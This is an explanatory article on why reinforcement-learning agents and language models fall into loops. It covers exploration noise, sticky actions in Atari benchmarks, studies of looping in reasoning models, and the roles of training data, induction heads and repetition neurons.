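The entropy bonus makes the agent often try the action it rates almost as highly as its first choice, but it tries the third action only about once in 30,000 steps. This is sensible if the third action is as bad as the agent thinks. But if the agent is confident and wrong, and the third action is the only way out of a loop, the entropy bonus does little to help, while epsilon-greedy tries that action after 30 steps on average.

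### When one deviation is not enough

The robot on the grid needed only one unusual move to escape, but other traps require several. For example, a robot may have to back out of a dead end three cells long while its policy keeps driving it back in.

Suppose that escape takes k deviating actions in a row, that each occurs with probability q independently of the others, and that any ordinary action sends the agent back to the beginning. Let Eₖ be the expected number of steps. The agent first needs k − 1 deviations in a row, which takes Eₖ₋₁ steps on average, and then one more step. With probability 1 − q that step fails and it has to start again:

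Eₖ = Eₖ₋₁ + 1 + (1 − q)·Eₖ, so Eₖ = (Eₖ₋₁ + 1)/q.

Starting from E₀ = 0, this gives

Eₖ = (q⁻ᵏ − 1)/(1 − q).

For q = 0.05, the wait is 20 steps for one deviation, 420 for two and about 8,400 for three. Each further deviation multiplies the wait by roughly 20.

The wait is long even if the robot does not lose all its progress. When each ordinary action takes it back only one cell, moving three cells still takes about 8,000 steps. Adding more noise shortens the wait, which falls to 14 steps with q = 0.5, but then half of the robot's actions are deviations.

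Dabney and colleagues make the same point about epsilon-greedy, under which any particular sequence of k exploratory actions has probability (ε/|A|)ᵏ. Raising ε makes all such sequences equally more likely, so walking steadily in one direction is still no more likely than jittering on the spot. In their simulations on an open grid, an agent with ε of 0.5 or less hardly ever left a narrow band around its usual path.

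### Noise that lasts several steps

The wait is much shorter if deviations come in runs. Suppose the agent still deviates on a fraction q of its steps, but always k times in a row. For every run of k deviations there are then k(1 − q)/q ordinary steps on average, so the expected wait, including the run itself, is k(1 − q)/q + k = k/q steps.

| Deviations needed in a row | Independent noise, q = 0.05 | Noise in runs of the right length |
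|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 420 | 40 |
| 3 | 8,420 | 60 |
| 5 | about 3.4 million | 100 |

The wait now grows in proportion to k instead of exponentially. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of persistent noise, because it assumes that every run has the right length and direction.

Designers rarely know how long an agent should repeat a random action, so Dabney and colleagues draw the length at random. Their agent picks a random action with probability ε and repeats it for n steps, where the probability of n is proportional to 1/n². About 24% of runs last at least three steps, 6% at least ten and 0.6% at least a hundred. In tests on 57 Atari games with R2D2, a strong game-playing agent, this raised the median score from 16.4 to 17.8 on a scale where 1 is human level. The human gap, which is the agent's average shortfall relative to human players across all the games, fell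 from 0.102 to 0.077. A more elaborate method that rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar screens lowered the median to 11.1.

Persistence can also create a temporary loop, because an agent that has committed to a random direction may run into a wall for thousands of steps. Dabney and colleagues expect their method to do worse than plain epsilon-greedy in mazes with frequent turns and on grids with hidden mines. *State-Novelty Guided Action Persistence in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that choosing how long to persist from a fixed distribution was ineffective in complex tasks, especially those involving physical contact. Its method instead sets the length according to how unfamiliar the current state is.

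Robots with continuous controls usually add a random number to each motor command. If the numbers are independent, they largely cancel out. After 100 steps of noise of size 1, the typical net push is about 10, whereas a constant push of size 1 would add up to 100. Engineers name noise by colour according to how much it persists from step to step. White noise is independent at each step, red noise drifts slowly like a random walk, and pink noise lies halfway between them. In *Pink Noise Is All You Need*, Eberhard, Hollenstein and colleagues (2023) found that pink noise clearly outperformed the other two across a wide range of tasks, and recommended it as the default. For the PPO algorithm, *Colored Noise in PPO* (2023) recommends noise halfway between white and pink. Some persistence helps, but the best amount depends on the learning method.

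A newer approach has the agent choose a sequence of actions, called a chunk, and carry it out before choosing again. Li, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, argue that chunks resemble skills, such as moving in one direction, and take the robot further than single random actions, which tend to leave it near its starting point. Adding chunks alone to an existing method worked poorly in their tests, so they also had to keep the chunks close to recorded examples of sensible behaviour.

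A robot can't react while it is carrying out a long chunk. If it chooses a new chunk at every step instead, it may switch back and forth between two good plans. *Bidirectional Decoding* (Liu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that learned from both left- and right-handed demonstrators, and whose movements become jittery from this switching when it tries to catch a moving trolley. The paper's method samples many chunks at each step and prefers those that agree with the previous choice. A second criterion favours the samples of a stronger policy over those of a weaker one. Together, the two criteria improved the performance of existing robot policies by more than 32% in relative terms.

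### Sticky actions

Noise can also come from the environment. The Arcade Learning Environment, a widely used test for game-playing agents, runs games for the Atari 2600, which has no source of random numbers. Almost every game starts in the same state and responds in the same way to the same inputs. This determinism can trap an agent in a loop, and it also allows an agent to succeed by memorising a sequence of inputs and ignoring the screen.

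Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with the Brute, a program that records every sequence of actions it has tried and replays the best one, occasionally taking a random action to look for improvements. In an earlier comparison, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

To tell memorisers from agents that respond to the game, Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions. When the agent chooses action a, the environment actually executes

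Aₜ = a, with probability 1 − ς

Aₜ = the previously executed action, with probability ς

They set ς to 0.25 and trained each agent for 50 million frames, with these average scores:

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
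| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute's scores collapsed under sticky actions, but DQN's barely changed, partly because the disturbance is mild. On each frame, the environment has a 0.25 probability of repeating the previous action instead of taking the new one. If an agent holds each action for four frames, a new action has only a 0.25⁴ = 0.4% chance of never taking effect. Three-quarters of new actions take effect at once, and most of the others are only one frame late. Machado and colleagues preferred sticky actions to replacing actions with random ones, because in a game such as Q*bert a single wrong move can send the character off the edge of a pyramid. They also rejected the common practice of starting each game with a random number of idle steps, because everything after the start remains deterministic and programs like the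 Brute still do well.

Sticky actions are a weak remedy for loops. They remove the determinism that the finite-state argument requires, and they can disrupt an agent that alternates between left and right. But if an agent keeps choosing the same action, replacing the new action with the previous one changes nothing. For example, sticky actions would never start a game of Breakout that is frozen because the agent never presses fire.

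Sticky actions are now the official recommendation, though many researchers do not use them. The Arcade Learning Environment has offered the option since 2015, according to the Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* (2026). The foundation's current documentation describes two families of Atari environments. The "v5" family follows Machado and colleagues and repeats actions with 25% probability. The older "NoFrameskip-v4" family, which the documentation calls the most popular, has no sticky actions. They are also off by default in EnvPool, a tool for running many games at once, and in the Atari environment described in Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*.

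### Sampling a robot's movements

*RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026) measured how the usefulness of randomness changes as a robot's policy improves. The RLDX-1 model controls robots from camera images and written instructions. It generates a chunk of future actions by starting from random numbers and transforming them step by step. Kim, Jang and colleagues had a humanoid robot twist a light bulb in its socket until the bulb lit up, and counted the twists it attempted. The policy first learned from human demonstrations and then went through three rounds of reinforcement learning.

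For test-time sampling, the team multiplied the initial random numbers by 1.5, generated eight chunks at each decision and had the robot carry out the one that a separate network, the critic, predicted would turn out best. After the first round of reinforcement learning, this reduced the mean number of attempts from 8.5 ± 2.8 to 4.9 ± 1.3, fewer than the second-round policy needed without sampling. But sampling increased the mean for the second-round policy by 2.3 attempts and for the third-round policy by 2.2, from 4.1 to 6.3.

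Kim and colleagues conclude that sampling works as a form of exploration. An early policy misses some useful movements, which the critic can identify among the samples. A nearly finished policy already moves well, and sampling pulls it away from its best actions. Generating 32 chunks instead of eight did not help further, with a mean of 5.7 attempts. More noise might have produced more varied chunks for the critic to rank, since the best chunk stood out clearly only at temperatures above 2, but the team considered such temperatures unsafe on a physical robot.

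These numbers come from a single task, and the early gain depended on the critic as well as the noise. They are also only indirect evidence about loops, because repeated twists are not necessarily a loop. A twist that does not light the bulb may still have turned it a little.

### False observations in a mechanical puzzle

The Lockbox study by Zenkri and Brock, in which the noise was in the observations, is more direct evidence. The Lockbox has four movable joints, each with two positions. Whether a joint can move depends on the positions of the others, and the agent has to work out this pattern by trial and error. It succeeds if it moves the target joint within 20 steps.

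The study began with a physical robot: OpenAI's model o1 chose which joints to move, and a robot arm moved them. In ten trials for each type of input, o1 solved the puzzle 80% of the time, whether it received ordinary camera images, images with depth information or an exact written description of the joints. Surprisingly, it took 11 steps to reach that rate with ordinary images and 15 with the exact description, even though it misread the result of its action 21.7% of the time with images and only 4.9% of the time with the description. A hand-written strategy based on human behaviour solved every trial.

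Zenkri and Brock suspected that the misreadings were helping. To test this, they switched to a simulation with written descriptions and, with some probability, reported the opposite of an action's true outcome. For example, a joint that had not moved might be reported as having moved, but the puzzle was unaffected. They used GPT-4o, a cheaper model, and ran 30 trials at each of seven flip probabilities from 0% to 60%.

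GPT-4o solved 23.3% of the trials when reports were accurate. Its success rate peaked at about 2.85 times that, or roughly two trials in three, when the flip probability was 40%, and fell with more noise. A report that is wrong 40% of the time carries at most 3% of the information in an accurate one. GPT-4o therefore did best when the feedback on its actions was almost uninformative, which suggests that it made poor use of accurate feedback.

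The proposed explanation is that false reports break loops. If a joint is stuck, trying it changes nothing, so the model receives the same input again, and nothing in that input prompts a different action. A false report changes the input. Zenkri and Brock counted a loop whenever a sequence of three or more actions occurred at least twice in a trial. Loops occurred in about 80% of trials without noise and were about 26% less frequent at a flip probability of 40%. Across the experiment, loops were negatively correlated with success (−0.69).

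The rise in success is probably real. With 30 trials at each noise level, the gap between 23% and about 66% is more than three times its standard error, although the exact noise level at which success peaks is much less certain. The evidence that loops explain the rise is weaker. The share of trials containing a loop appears to have fallen from about 80% without noise to about 60% with it. Even if every trial with a loop failed and every other trial succeeded, that drop would have raised success by only about 20 points, but success rose by about 43. Noise must also have helped in some other way, perhaps by making loops shorter.

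The causation could also run the other way, because a trial ends when the agent succeeds and a shorter trial leaves less time for repetition. An agent that picked joints at random would repeat some sequence of three in about three-quarters of 20-step trials, but in only about a fifth of 10-step trials. Anything that made the agent succeed faster would therefore reduce the number of loops by this definition.

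Zenkri and Brock say the simulation supports a plausible mechanism but does not directly explain the robot results, which came from a different model. They also note that both models come from one company and are no longer state of the art, and that they tested only one puzzle layout. They do not recommend false observations as a way to improve agents. The hand-written strategy received accurate information and solved the puzzle every time, so the better remedy is an agent that learns from its failed attempts.

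## How language models enter loops

Under greedy decoding, a language model repeats a sentence only if it assigns the highest probability to each token of the repetition. An explanation of how loops start must therefore cover why models learn to assign repetition such high probability.

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed how common repetition was in early models. They had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of 5,000 web pages for up to 200 tokens, and counted a text as repetitive if it ended in a phrase repeated at least three times. Under greedy decoding, 73.66% of texts were repetitive, compared with 0.36% with top-p truncation at p = 0.95 and 0.28% of human texts.

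The model's own greedy text was also far more predictable to it than human writing. Its average uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to a choice among 12 equally likely options for human text, and 1.5 for greedy text. Holtzman and colleagues suggested that people avoid stating the obvious, so text in which every word is as predictable as possible does not resemble human writing. They therefore doubted that larger models trained in the same way would solve the problem.

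### Repetition in the training data

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, looked for the cause in the text that models learn from. Their main measure, rep-2, is the share of two-word sequences that are not new:

rep-2 = 1 − (number of distinct pairs) / (number of pairs)

They sorted each of five datasets by this measure, split it into six parts of equal word count, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text and amplified the repetition more than tenfold. On Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, human text has a rep-2 of 3.6%, while text generated by greedy decoding from a model trained on the whole collection has a rep-2 of 47.1%.

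Repetitive texts may also differ in other ways, so Li and colleagues intervened in training by hiding repeated word sequences from the model's attention with a probability of 60%. This reduced rep-2 from 47.1% to 9.8%, whereas hiding the same number of random tokens only reduced it to 38.3%. The model also became worse at predicting real text, which suggests why models learn to copy. An article's topic words tend to recur, so a model predicts them better if it can look back at earlier occurrences.

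Training data may also explain why chatbots loop less than their predecessors. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 had a rep-2 of 47.8% before further training. Training it on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition, lowered this to 15.1%. Training it on instructions built from Wikipedia text, which was about twice as repetitive as Alpaca, raised it to 54.1%. Increasing model size helped less. In one family of models, repetition fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters, but even the 66-billion version remained repetitive.

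However, training data do not fully determine how often a model loops. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared models of similar size trained on the same text. Each model received only the last two tokens and always produced the most probable next one, starting from 96 random pairs. Pythia-160M ended up repeating a single token forever from 43% of the starts, and GPT-Neo-125M from 5%. This test is far from ordinary use, since nine tokens of earlier text are enough to change the results. Vera Zúñiga says it cannot refute the experiments by Li and colleagues.

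### Which reasoning models loop

Looping became a serious problem again with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. In a December 2025 study, later accepted at ICML 2026, Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). They collected 20 responses of up to 30,000 tokens for each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times.

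| Model | Looping under greedy decoding |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B (teacher of OpenThinker3) | 4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

The criterion is strict to avoid counting harmless repetition. When Pipis and colleagues lowered it to 10 tokens appearing 10 times, 49% of QwQ-32B's responses met it, but nearly all of the additional cases they inspected were harmless, such as an algebraic expression the model needed several times.

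Within each family, larger models looped less. Both OpenThinker3 models, which were distilled, meaning trained on a teacher model's outputs, looped more often than their teacher. Both patterns also appeared on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Reinforcement learning made little difference in the only available comparison, between Phi-4-reasoning and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which is the same model with a small amount of reinforcement learning added.

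Most models also looped significantly more often on harder problems. Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems by how often a model solved them at temperature 0.8, then compared how often it looped under greedy decoding on the 20 hardest and the 20 easiest. The Phi-4 models were the exception because they often found the answer and then endlessly repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text", which happens more often on problems they can solve.

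Ordinary chat versions of the Qwen and Phi-4 models hardly looped. Pipis and colleagues attribute this to the content of reasoning text, in which restating the problem and starting again are common. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that models amplify repetition in their training data.

The comparison between student and teacher is the most informative of these results, because a student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop as often as the teacher. Pipis and colleagues call deviations from those probabilities errors in learning. The effects of size and difficulty also suggest that these errors contribute to looping, because errors are more likely with small models and hard problems.

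### Is it really a matter of size?

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, report no significant correlation between looping and either model size or distillation. They tested models on LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks chosen to provoke loops, such as long division, logical paradoxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They counted loops of digits and loops of statements separately, and their own figures for two families look different once the two kinds are kept apart:

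| Model | Statement loops | Digit loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.9% | 17.1% | 62.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.1% | 19.1% | 56.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.4% | 18.9% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.4% | 22.0% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.3% | 26.4% | 30.7% |

In both families, statement loops become rarer as models get larger, but digit loops do not. In Qwen3, digit loops become more common, so the decline in statement loops does not show in the totals. The examples that Pipis and colleagues analyse are statement loops, so the two studies agree more on this point than their conclusions suggest.

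Size alone does not easily explain the differences between model families, since Qwen3-8B loops less than an R1-Distill-Qwen model four times as large. A version of Qwen3-8B distilled from a later DeepSeek model looped on 15.4% of the tasks, about half as often as the ordinary Qwen3-8B, so distillation does not in itself increase looping.

Pruning gives more direct evidence, because it removes parts of a trained model and leaves its training data unchanged. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) pruned a model made up of many sub-networks, called experts, only some of which process each token. The intact model never ended in a loop on 120 test problems. With three-quarters of its experts removed, it ended in a loop on 44 of them, and the number it solved fell from 107 to 71. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) removed 70% of the weights from two R1-Distill-Qwen models. The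 probability that a step of useful reasoning led into circular reasoning rose from at most 3% in the intact models to more than 8%. Pruning damages a model as well as shrinking it, so these results are stronger evidence that errors in the learned probabilities cause loops than that small size itself does.

### A hard step next to an easy one

Pipis and colleagues trained small models on an artificial task with known correct probabilities to find out how errors in learning produce loops. The results below come from a corrected version of the study. In the original experiments, the models could see the padding, meaningless tokens that bring short training examples up to a standard length. The team retrained the affected models, which changed some results but not the main conclusions. The fault did not affect the tests on existing reasoning models.

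The task uses a star graph, in which several paths lead outward from a central node called the root. A separate start node is connected to the root, and the goal is at the end of one of the paths. The model reads a list of the graph's connections, along with the start and the goal, and then writes the nodes it visits one by one. The main version has five paths, each with four nodes beyond the root.

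The models learned from random walks. At each node, the walk moves one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3, much as a chain of thought sometimes advances and sometimes starts over. A model that learned these probabilities exactly would go straight to the goal under greedy decoding, because moving forward is the more likely choice at every node.

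Jumping back is easy to learn because the input includes the start node. Following a path is also easy because only one connection leads onward. The hard step is at the root, where the model has to work out which of the five paths leads to the goal.

Pipis and colleagues prove what happens if the model can't do this. Suppose there are n equally common kinds of situation, each with its own correct action. In the training data, the correct action occurs with probability 1 − p and an easy action, the same in every situation, with probability p. A learner that cannot tell the situations apart has to use the same probabilities in all of them: q₀ for the easy action and q₁, …, qₙ for the others. Training minimises the average loss

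−p·log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n)·Σᵢ log qᵢ

under the condition that the probabilities sum to one. At the minimum, the ratio of each term's weight to its probability must be the same for every action, so p/q₀ = ((1 − p)/n)/qᵢ. The weights already sum to one, which gives

q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n.

The learner correctly assigns the easy action probability p, but spreads the correct action's probability, 1 − p, evenly over n candidates. Greedy decoding then takes the easy action whenever p > (1 − p)/n, which simplifies to p > 1/(n + 1).

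On the star graph, p = 0.3 and n = 5, so jumping back has probability 0.3 and each path has probability 0.7/5 = 0.14. Greedy decoding picks the most probable single action, so the model jumps back to the start, moves to the root, and then jumps back again, even though it gives a total probability of 70% to leaving the root by one of the paths. Three indistinguishable paths, at 0.23 each, would be enough to cause this loop, but if there were only two, each would have probability 0.35 and the model would take one of them.

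Pipis and colleagues call this mechanism risk aversion, because the model keeps taking a safe, familiar action instead of attempting a difficult one. The name is a metaphor, since the learner in the proof doesn't weigh risks. Its probabilities are the best possible given what it can distinguish.

For a student that looks only at its current node, the softmax formula shows how temperature changes the outcome:

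| Temperature | Probability of jumping back from the root | Average visits to the root before leaving by a path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | never leaves |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 409 |
| 0.2 | 90% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 48% | 1.9 |
| 1 | 30% | 1.4 |

Pipis and colleagues trained a 12-layer language model with 85 million parameters and found that it mostly behaved like this student, even though language models can look at everything they have written so far. Under greedy decoding, it often moved back and forth between the start and the root. It reached the goal in only 5.48% of its attempts, while picking a path at random would succeed 20% of the time.

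Sampling at a higher temperature got the model out of the loop but raised its accuracy only to about 20%. The training walks never entered a wrong path, so the model had learned to return to the same path after every restart, whether or not it was the right one.

The team therefore trained another model on walks that also explored. On 20% of visits to the root, these walks took a wrong path to its end and then had to start over. At temperature 1, this model reached the goal in 72.25% of its attempts, whereas a perfect learner would nearly always reach it within the same length limit. The model's walks averaged 67.4 steps, 2.74 times the perfect learner's average of 24.6. Temperature let the model try other paths, but the model still gave the correct one too little probability. Pipis and colleagues conclude that temperature is a stopgap in such cases.

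The artificial task also reproduces the effects of difficulty and model size. With shorter paths, which make the correct choice at the root easier to learn, the 12-layer model did not loop. On a similar task with short paths, under greedy decoding, a 2-layer model jumped from the root back to the start about 10 times per attempt, and a 1-layer model did so about 53 times.

The proposition does not fully explain the small models, however. It predicts that they assign jumping back a probability of exactly 0.3, but in their greedy attempts the average was 0.47 for the 2-layer model and 0.75 for the 1-layer model. These averages give more weight to attempts with many loops; if every attempt counts equally, they are 0.36 and 0.53. Small models therefore also assign too much probability to the easy action, possibly because networks learn simple patterns first.

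### Small errors that persist

A model can also loop when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the task, the training walk chooses one of the five paths at random each time it reaches the root, follows it to the end, and returns to the start if the goal isn't there. The model only has to learn to give each path a probability of 0.2.

The model learns the path probabilities almost correctly, with errors of around 0.05. Greedy decoding always takes the path with the highest probability, however small the difference. The same path ranked highest on 80% of pairs of consecutive visits, compared with about 20% expected for five paths if the errors were independent between visits. With independent errors, the model would usually take a different path each time and soon find the goal.

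As a result, the greedy model visited its most visited path about 12 times per attempt and reached the goal in 44% of attempts. When it sampled at the positive temperatures the team tested, it visited that path about twice per attempt and reached the goal about 99% of the time.

At least part of the model's tendency to repeat its choices comes from what it learned about the graph and not from imitating its earlier choices. Pipis and colleagues looked at the path with the second-highest probability, which greedy decoding never takes. That path also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits.

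Temperature was an adequate remedy for looping in this version. At temperature 1, the model's walks averaged 29.56 steps, compared with 29.92 for a perfect learner. But a perfect learner is not very efficient here, because it copies a walk that keeps no record of the paths already tried. It needs five passes on average to find the right path, while an agent that never repeats a path needs three.

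A small change to the training walks removed the greedy model's loops. When a walk returned to the root, its probability of choosing a path it had already tried was 0.1 lower, and the untried paths shared the difference. On the second visit, the path already tried had a probability of 0.1 and each of the others 0.225, a gap large enough to outweigh the model's small errors. Trained on these walks, the greedy model never repeated a path and reached the goal every time. It had learned to eliminate wrong options, as the best strategy in the guessing game does. Sampling made this model slightly worse because it reintroduced some repeated visits.

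The two mechanisms can also combine to make a model repeat a path that has just failed. In a graph with ten paths, Pipis and colleagues used a training walk that took the correct path half of the time and otherwise chose among four wrong ones, each with a probability of 12.5%. A model that cannot recognise the correct path should at first give all ten the same probability. Once it has tried a wrong path and returned, it can recognise that path and give it the 12.5% probability learned from the training data. The other nine share the remaining 87.5%, or about 9.7% each. The failed path is now the most probable option, so a greedy model takes it again. With greedy decoding, the trained model visited its most frequent path about 17 times per attempt and reached the goal in 15% of attempts, compared with 80% at temperature 1.

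### A few looping examples are enough

Some texts in real training data repeat the same passage many times. To imitate this, Pipis and colleagues returned to the task with the hard step at the root and replaced 0.1% of the training walks with walks that only go back and forth between the start and the root. At the beginning of an attempt, the model behaved as before. But the longer it looped, the higher the probability it assigned to jumping back again, until that probability approached 1. In the version with exploration, the probability had stayed near 0.3 when the training data contained no looping examples.

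A perfect learner would show the same rise. An ordinary walk completes a full lap, from the start to the root and back, with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while a looping walk always completes it. The odds that the current text is one of the rare looping walks therefore grow by a factor of 1/0.21, or almost five, with each lap. By Bayes' rule, the correct probability of jumping back is 0.30 on the first visit to the root, 0.60 on the fifth and 0.99 on the eighth.

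The inference is right for the training data but wrong for the model's own output, where greedy decoding causes the repetitions. In the version without exploration, at a temperature of 0.2, the looping examples raised the average number of jumps from the root back to the start, from about 6 to 34, and cut accuracy from 20% to 10%.

The effect depends on an existing tendency to loop. In the task where every path is equally likely, Pipis and colleagues had to make 1% of the training walks loop to see a similar rise. Even then, it did little harm at positive temperatures, because sampling usually broke the repetition before it built up.

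### From star graphs to real models

A star graph has a few possible actions with known probabilities. In a real chain of thought, each action is a reasoning step that a model can word in countless ways, so nobody can list all the actions and their probabilities. Pipis and colleagues acknowledge this difference and note that several causes of looping probably act at once in real models.

They looked for traces of the mechanisms in two looping responses by OpenThinker3-1.5B. For the problem about sorting letters into two-letter words, they cut the response off where its final loop began and had both the student and its teacher, QwQ-32B, continue from there. Under greedy decoding, all five of the student's continuations looped and none of the teacher's did. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model and had GPT-5 judge whether each contained an insight needed for the solution:

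| Temperature | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| 1 | 8 of 50 | 32 of 50 |

The mechanism with the hard step predicts this. The student gives the useful step far too little probability, and a higher temperature only partly corrects that. The reasoning models as a group showed the same pattern. At high temperatures the loops largely disappeared, but the OpenThinker3 models still wrote much longer responses than their teacher. Two responses to two problems are weak evidence, though, and a student could give useful steps too little probability for reasons other than those in the proposition.

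Duan and colleagues provide some independent support. They found that statement loops usually begin at an impasse, where the model cannot find the next step but does not stop. It writes more and more sentences beginning with words such as "But" and "Wait", and rephrases the same ideas before it starts repeating itself verbatim. Reconsidering is an easy action that reasoning models have seen many times in training, so it could play the same role as jumping back to the start.

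If errors in learning cause loops, the most thorough remedy is better training. Pipis and colleagues suggest finding the points in a teacher's text that the student predicts poorly and adding short hints there, but they have not tested this. *Jais 3* (2026), which cites their study, describes an added training stage that teaches a model to choose a different token where a loop would begin.

A better model is much less useful once a loop is under way. In the other response, about numbers divisible by 22, the teacher corrected the student's mistake every time it took over at the first contradiction. When it took over after the student had settled into its final loop, all five of its greedy continuations looped as well. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) found the same on a larger scale. When the teacher, Qwen3-8B, greedily continued a student model's responses that had been cut off 200 tokens after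 they began to repeat, it carried on the student's loop in 93% of cases.

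## How repetition reinforces itself

Whatever starts a loop, the repeated text in the context helps to keep it going.

*Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured the strength of this effect. The researchers repeated a sentence up to 100 times, fed the result to a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles, and recorded the probability the model gave to each token in each copy. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens. With further copies, the average probability kept rising until it levelled off, a pattern called self-reinforcement.

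The effect was stronger for sentences to which the model already assigned a high probability, which greedy decoding tends to produce. It also appeared, more weakly, in strings of random tokens, which the model cannot have learned in training. Only 0.02% of the sentences in its training data repeated the previous one. The model had apparently learned a general rule for copying, which Xu and colleagues call a shortcut.

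Chen and Wang repeated the measurement in 2026 on eleven newer open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using up to 200 copies. They report log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which still grow visibly when the token's probability p is close to one. The log-odds of a typical token rose steeply over the first few copies, then slowly in most models. After 200 copies, they ranged from 6 in Llama-3.2-3B, a probability of 99.75%, to 18 in Gemma-2-9B, which leaves a chance of about one in 66 million for any other token. If every token of a 20-token loop were this predictable, the chance of leaving the loop during one pass would be about 1 in 21 for the first model and 1 in 3 million for the second. The real chances are higher because some tokens in a sentence are less predictable than the typical one, and the model is most likely to leave the loop at those tokens.

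The effect also occurs in speech. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) studied models that listen and talk at the same time and can get stuck on words such as "yeah" and "okay". In one of them, PersonaPlex, the word that came to dominate was already becoming more frequent before the loop began. The researchers also inserted the word "purple" into a conversation that had not contained it. The more times they inserted it, the more often both models they tested said it.

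### A falling chance of escape

The robot on the grid had the same chance of escape on every lap, but self-reinforcement lowers a language model's chance with each copy. Suppose a loop starts with a 30% chance of ending on each pass, and compare a constant chance with one that halves after every pass:

| Passes | Still looping, constant chance | Still looping, halving chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
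| 2 | 49% | 60% |
| 5 | 17% | 52% |
| 10 | 3% | 51% |
| No limit | 0% | 51% |

In the right-hand column, a loop that survives the first few passes will probably never end, even though it could end on any pass. Chen and Wang prove that, when sampling without truncation, a loop can last forever with positive probability exactly when the escape chances on all passes add up to a finite number. In this column, the sum is 0.6. If the escape chance never falls below some positive minimum, the loop eventually ends.

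Halving is only an illustration. The measured curves flatten, which suggests some chance of escape remains, but a response may reach its length limit before it escapes. Truncated sampling can also remove that chance entirely. In either case, an intervention is more likely to work early, while the model still gives other tokens some probability.

### Heads that copy

Induction heads, a type of attention head, are the usual explanation for the copying. Each attention head in a language model weights the earlier tokens in the context and passes on information from those with the highest weights. An induction head gives a high weight to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and so makes the model more likely to repeat it. One loop shown by Xu and colleagues repeats the sentence "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands". When the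 model reaches "South" for the second time, an induction head can give a high weight to the "Crater" after the first "South" and so make "Crater" more probable. Each further copy of the sentence adds another "South" followed by "Crater" for the head to match.

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) tested this in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* by switching off induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B. To find these heads, they fed the model random sequences that repeated four times and measured how much attention each head paid to the earlier copies. They then took 100 repetitive texts generated by greedy decoding and switched off the strongest 31 of the model's 1,024 heads at the point where each text began to repeat.

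Switching off some induction heads sharply reduced repetition. But switching off randomly chosen heads also reduced it somewhat, and switching off more induction heads brought it back. Damage to the model may explain the rebound, since pruned models also loop more.

The heads also help the model learn from examples. Given ten labelled examples, the intact model could learn to tell patterns such as "XHXH" from random letters. Removing its 31 strongest induction heads reduced the share of patterns it recognised by 53 to 77 percentage points across five such tasks. A model needs to copy from its context to learn this way, so stopping loops by removing that ability would also impair its learning.

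### Neurons and features tied to repetition

Neurons are much smaller units than heads, so switching them off might do less damage. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) compared the activity of every neuron in four models over the 30 tokens before and the 30 tokens after a repetition began. A small number became much more active, and their activity grew as the repetition continued.

When Hiraoka and Inui set these neurons to zero at the start of a repetition, the number of repetitive texts fell by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. When they raised the neurons' activity in texts without repetition, more of those texts became repetitive. In one example, the model finished its sentence and then copied passages from before the intervention, which suggests the neurons promote copying in general. However, Hiraoka and Inui note that these neurons leave about 70% of the repetition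 unexplained. Raising the activity of randomly chosen neurons also caused many repetitions, though fewer than raising the activity of these neurons did.

The side effects of switching off repetition neurons depend on which layers they are in. In tests by Doan and colleagues, switching off 250 of them in the last fifth of the layers reduced repetition by up to 40%, but it harmed pattern recognition nearly as much as removing induction heads did. Switching off 250 in the middle layers also reduced repetition, but it lowered pattern recognition by at most 7 points and barely harmed machine translation.

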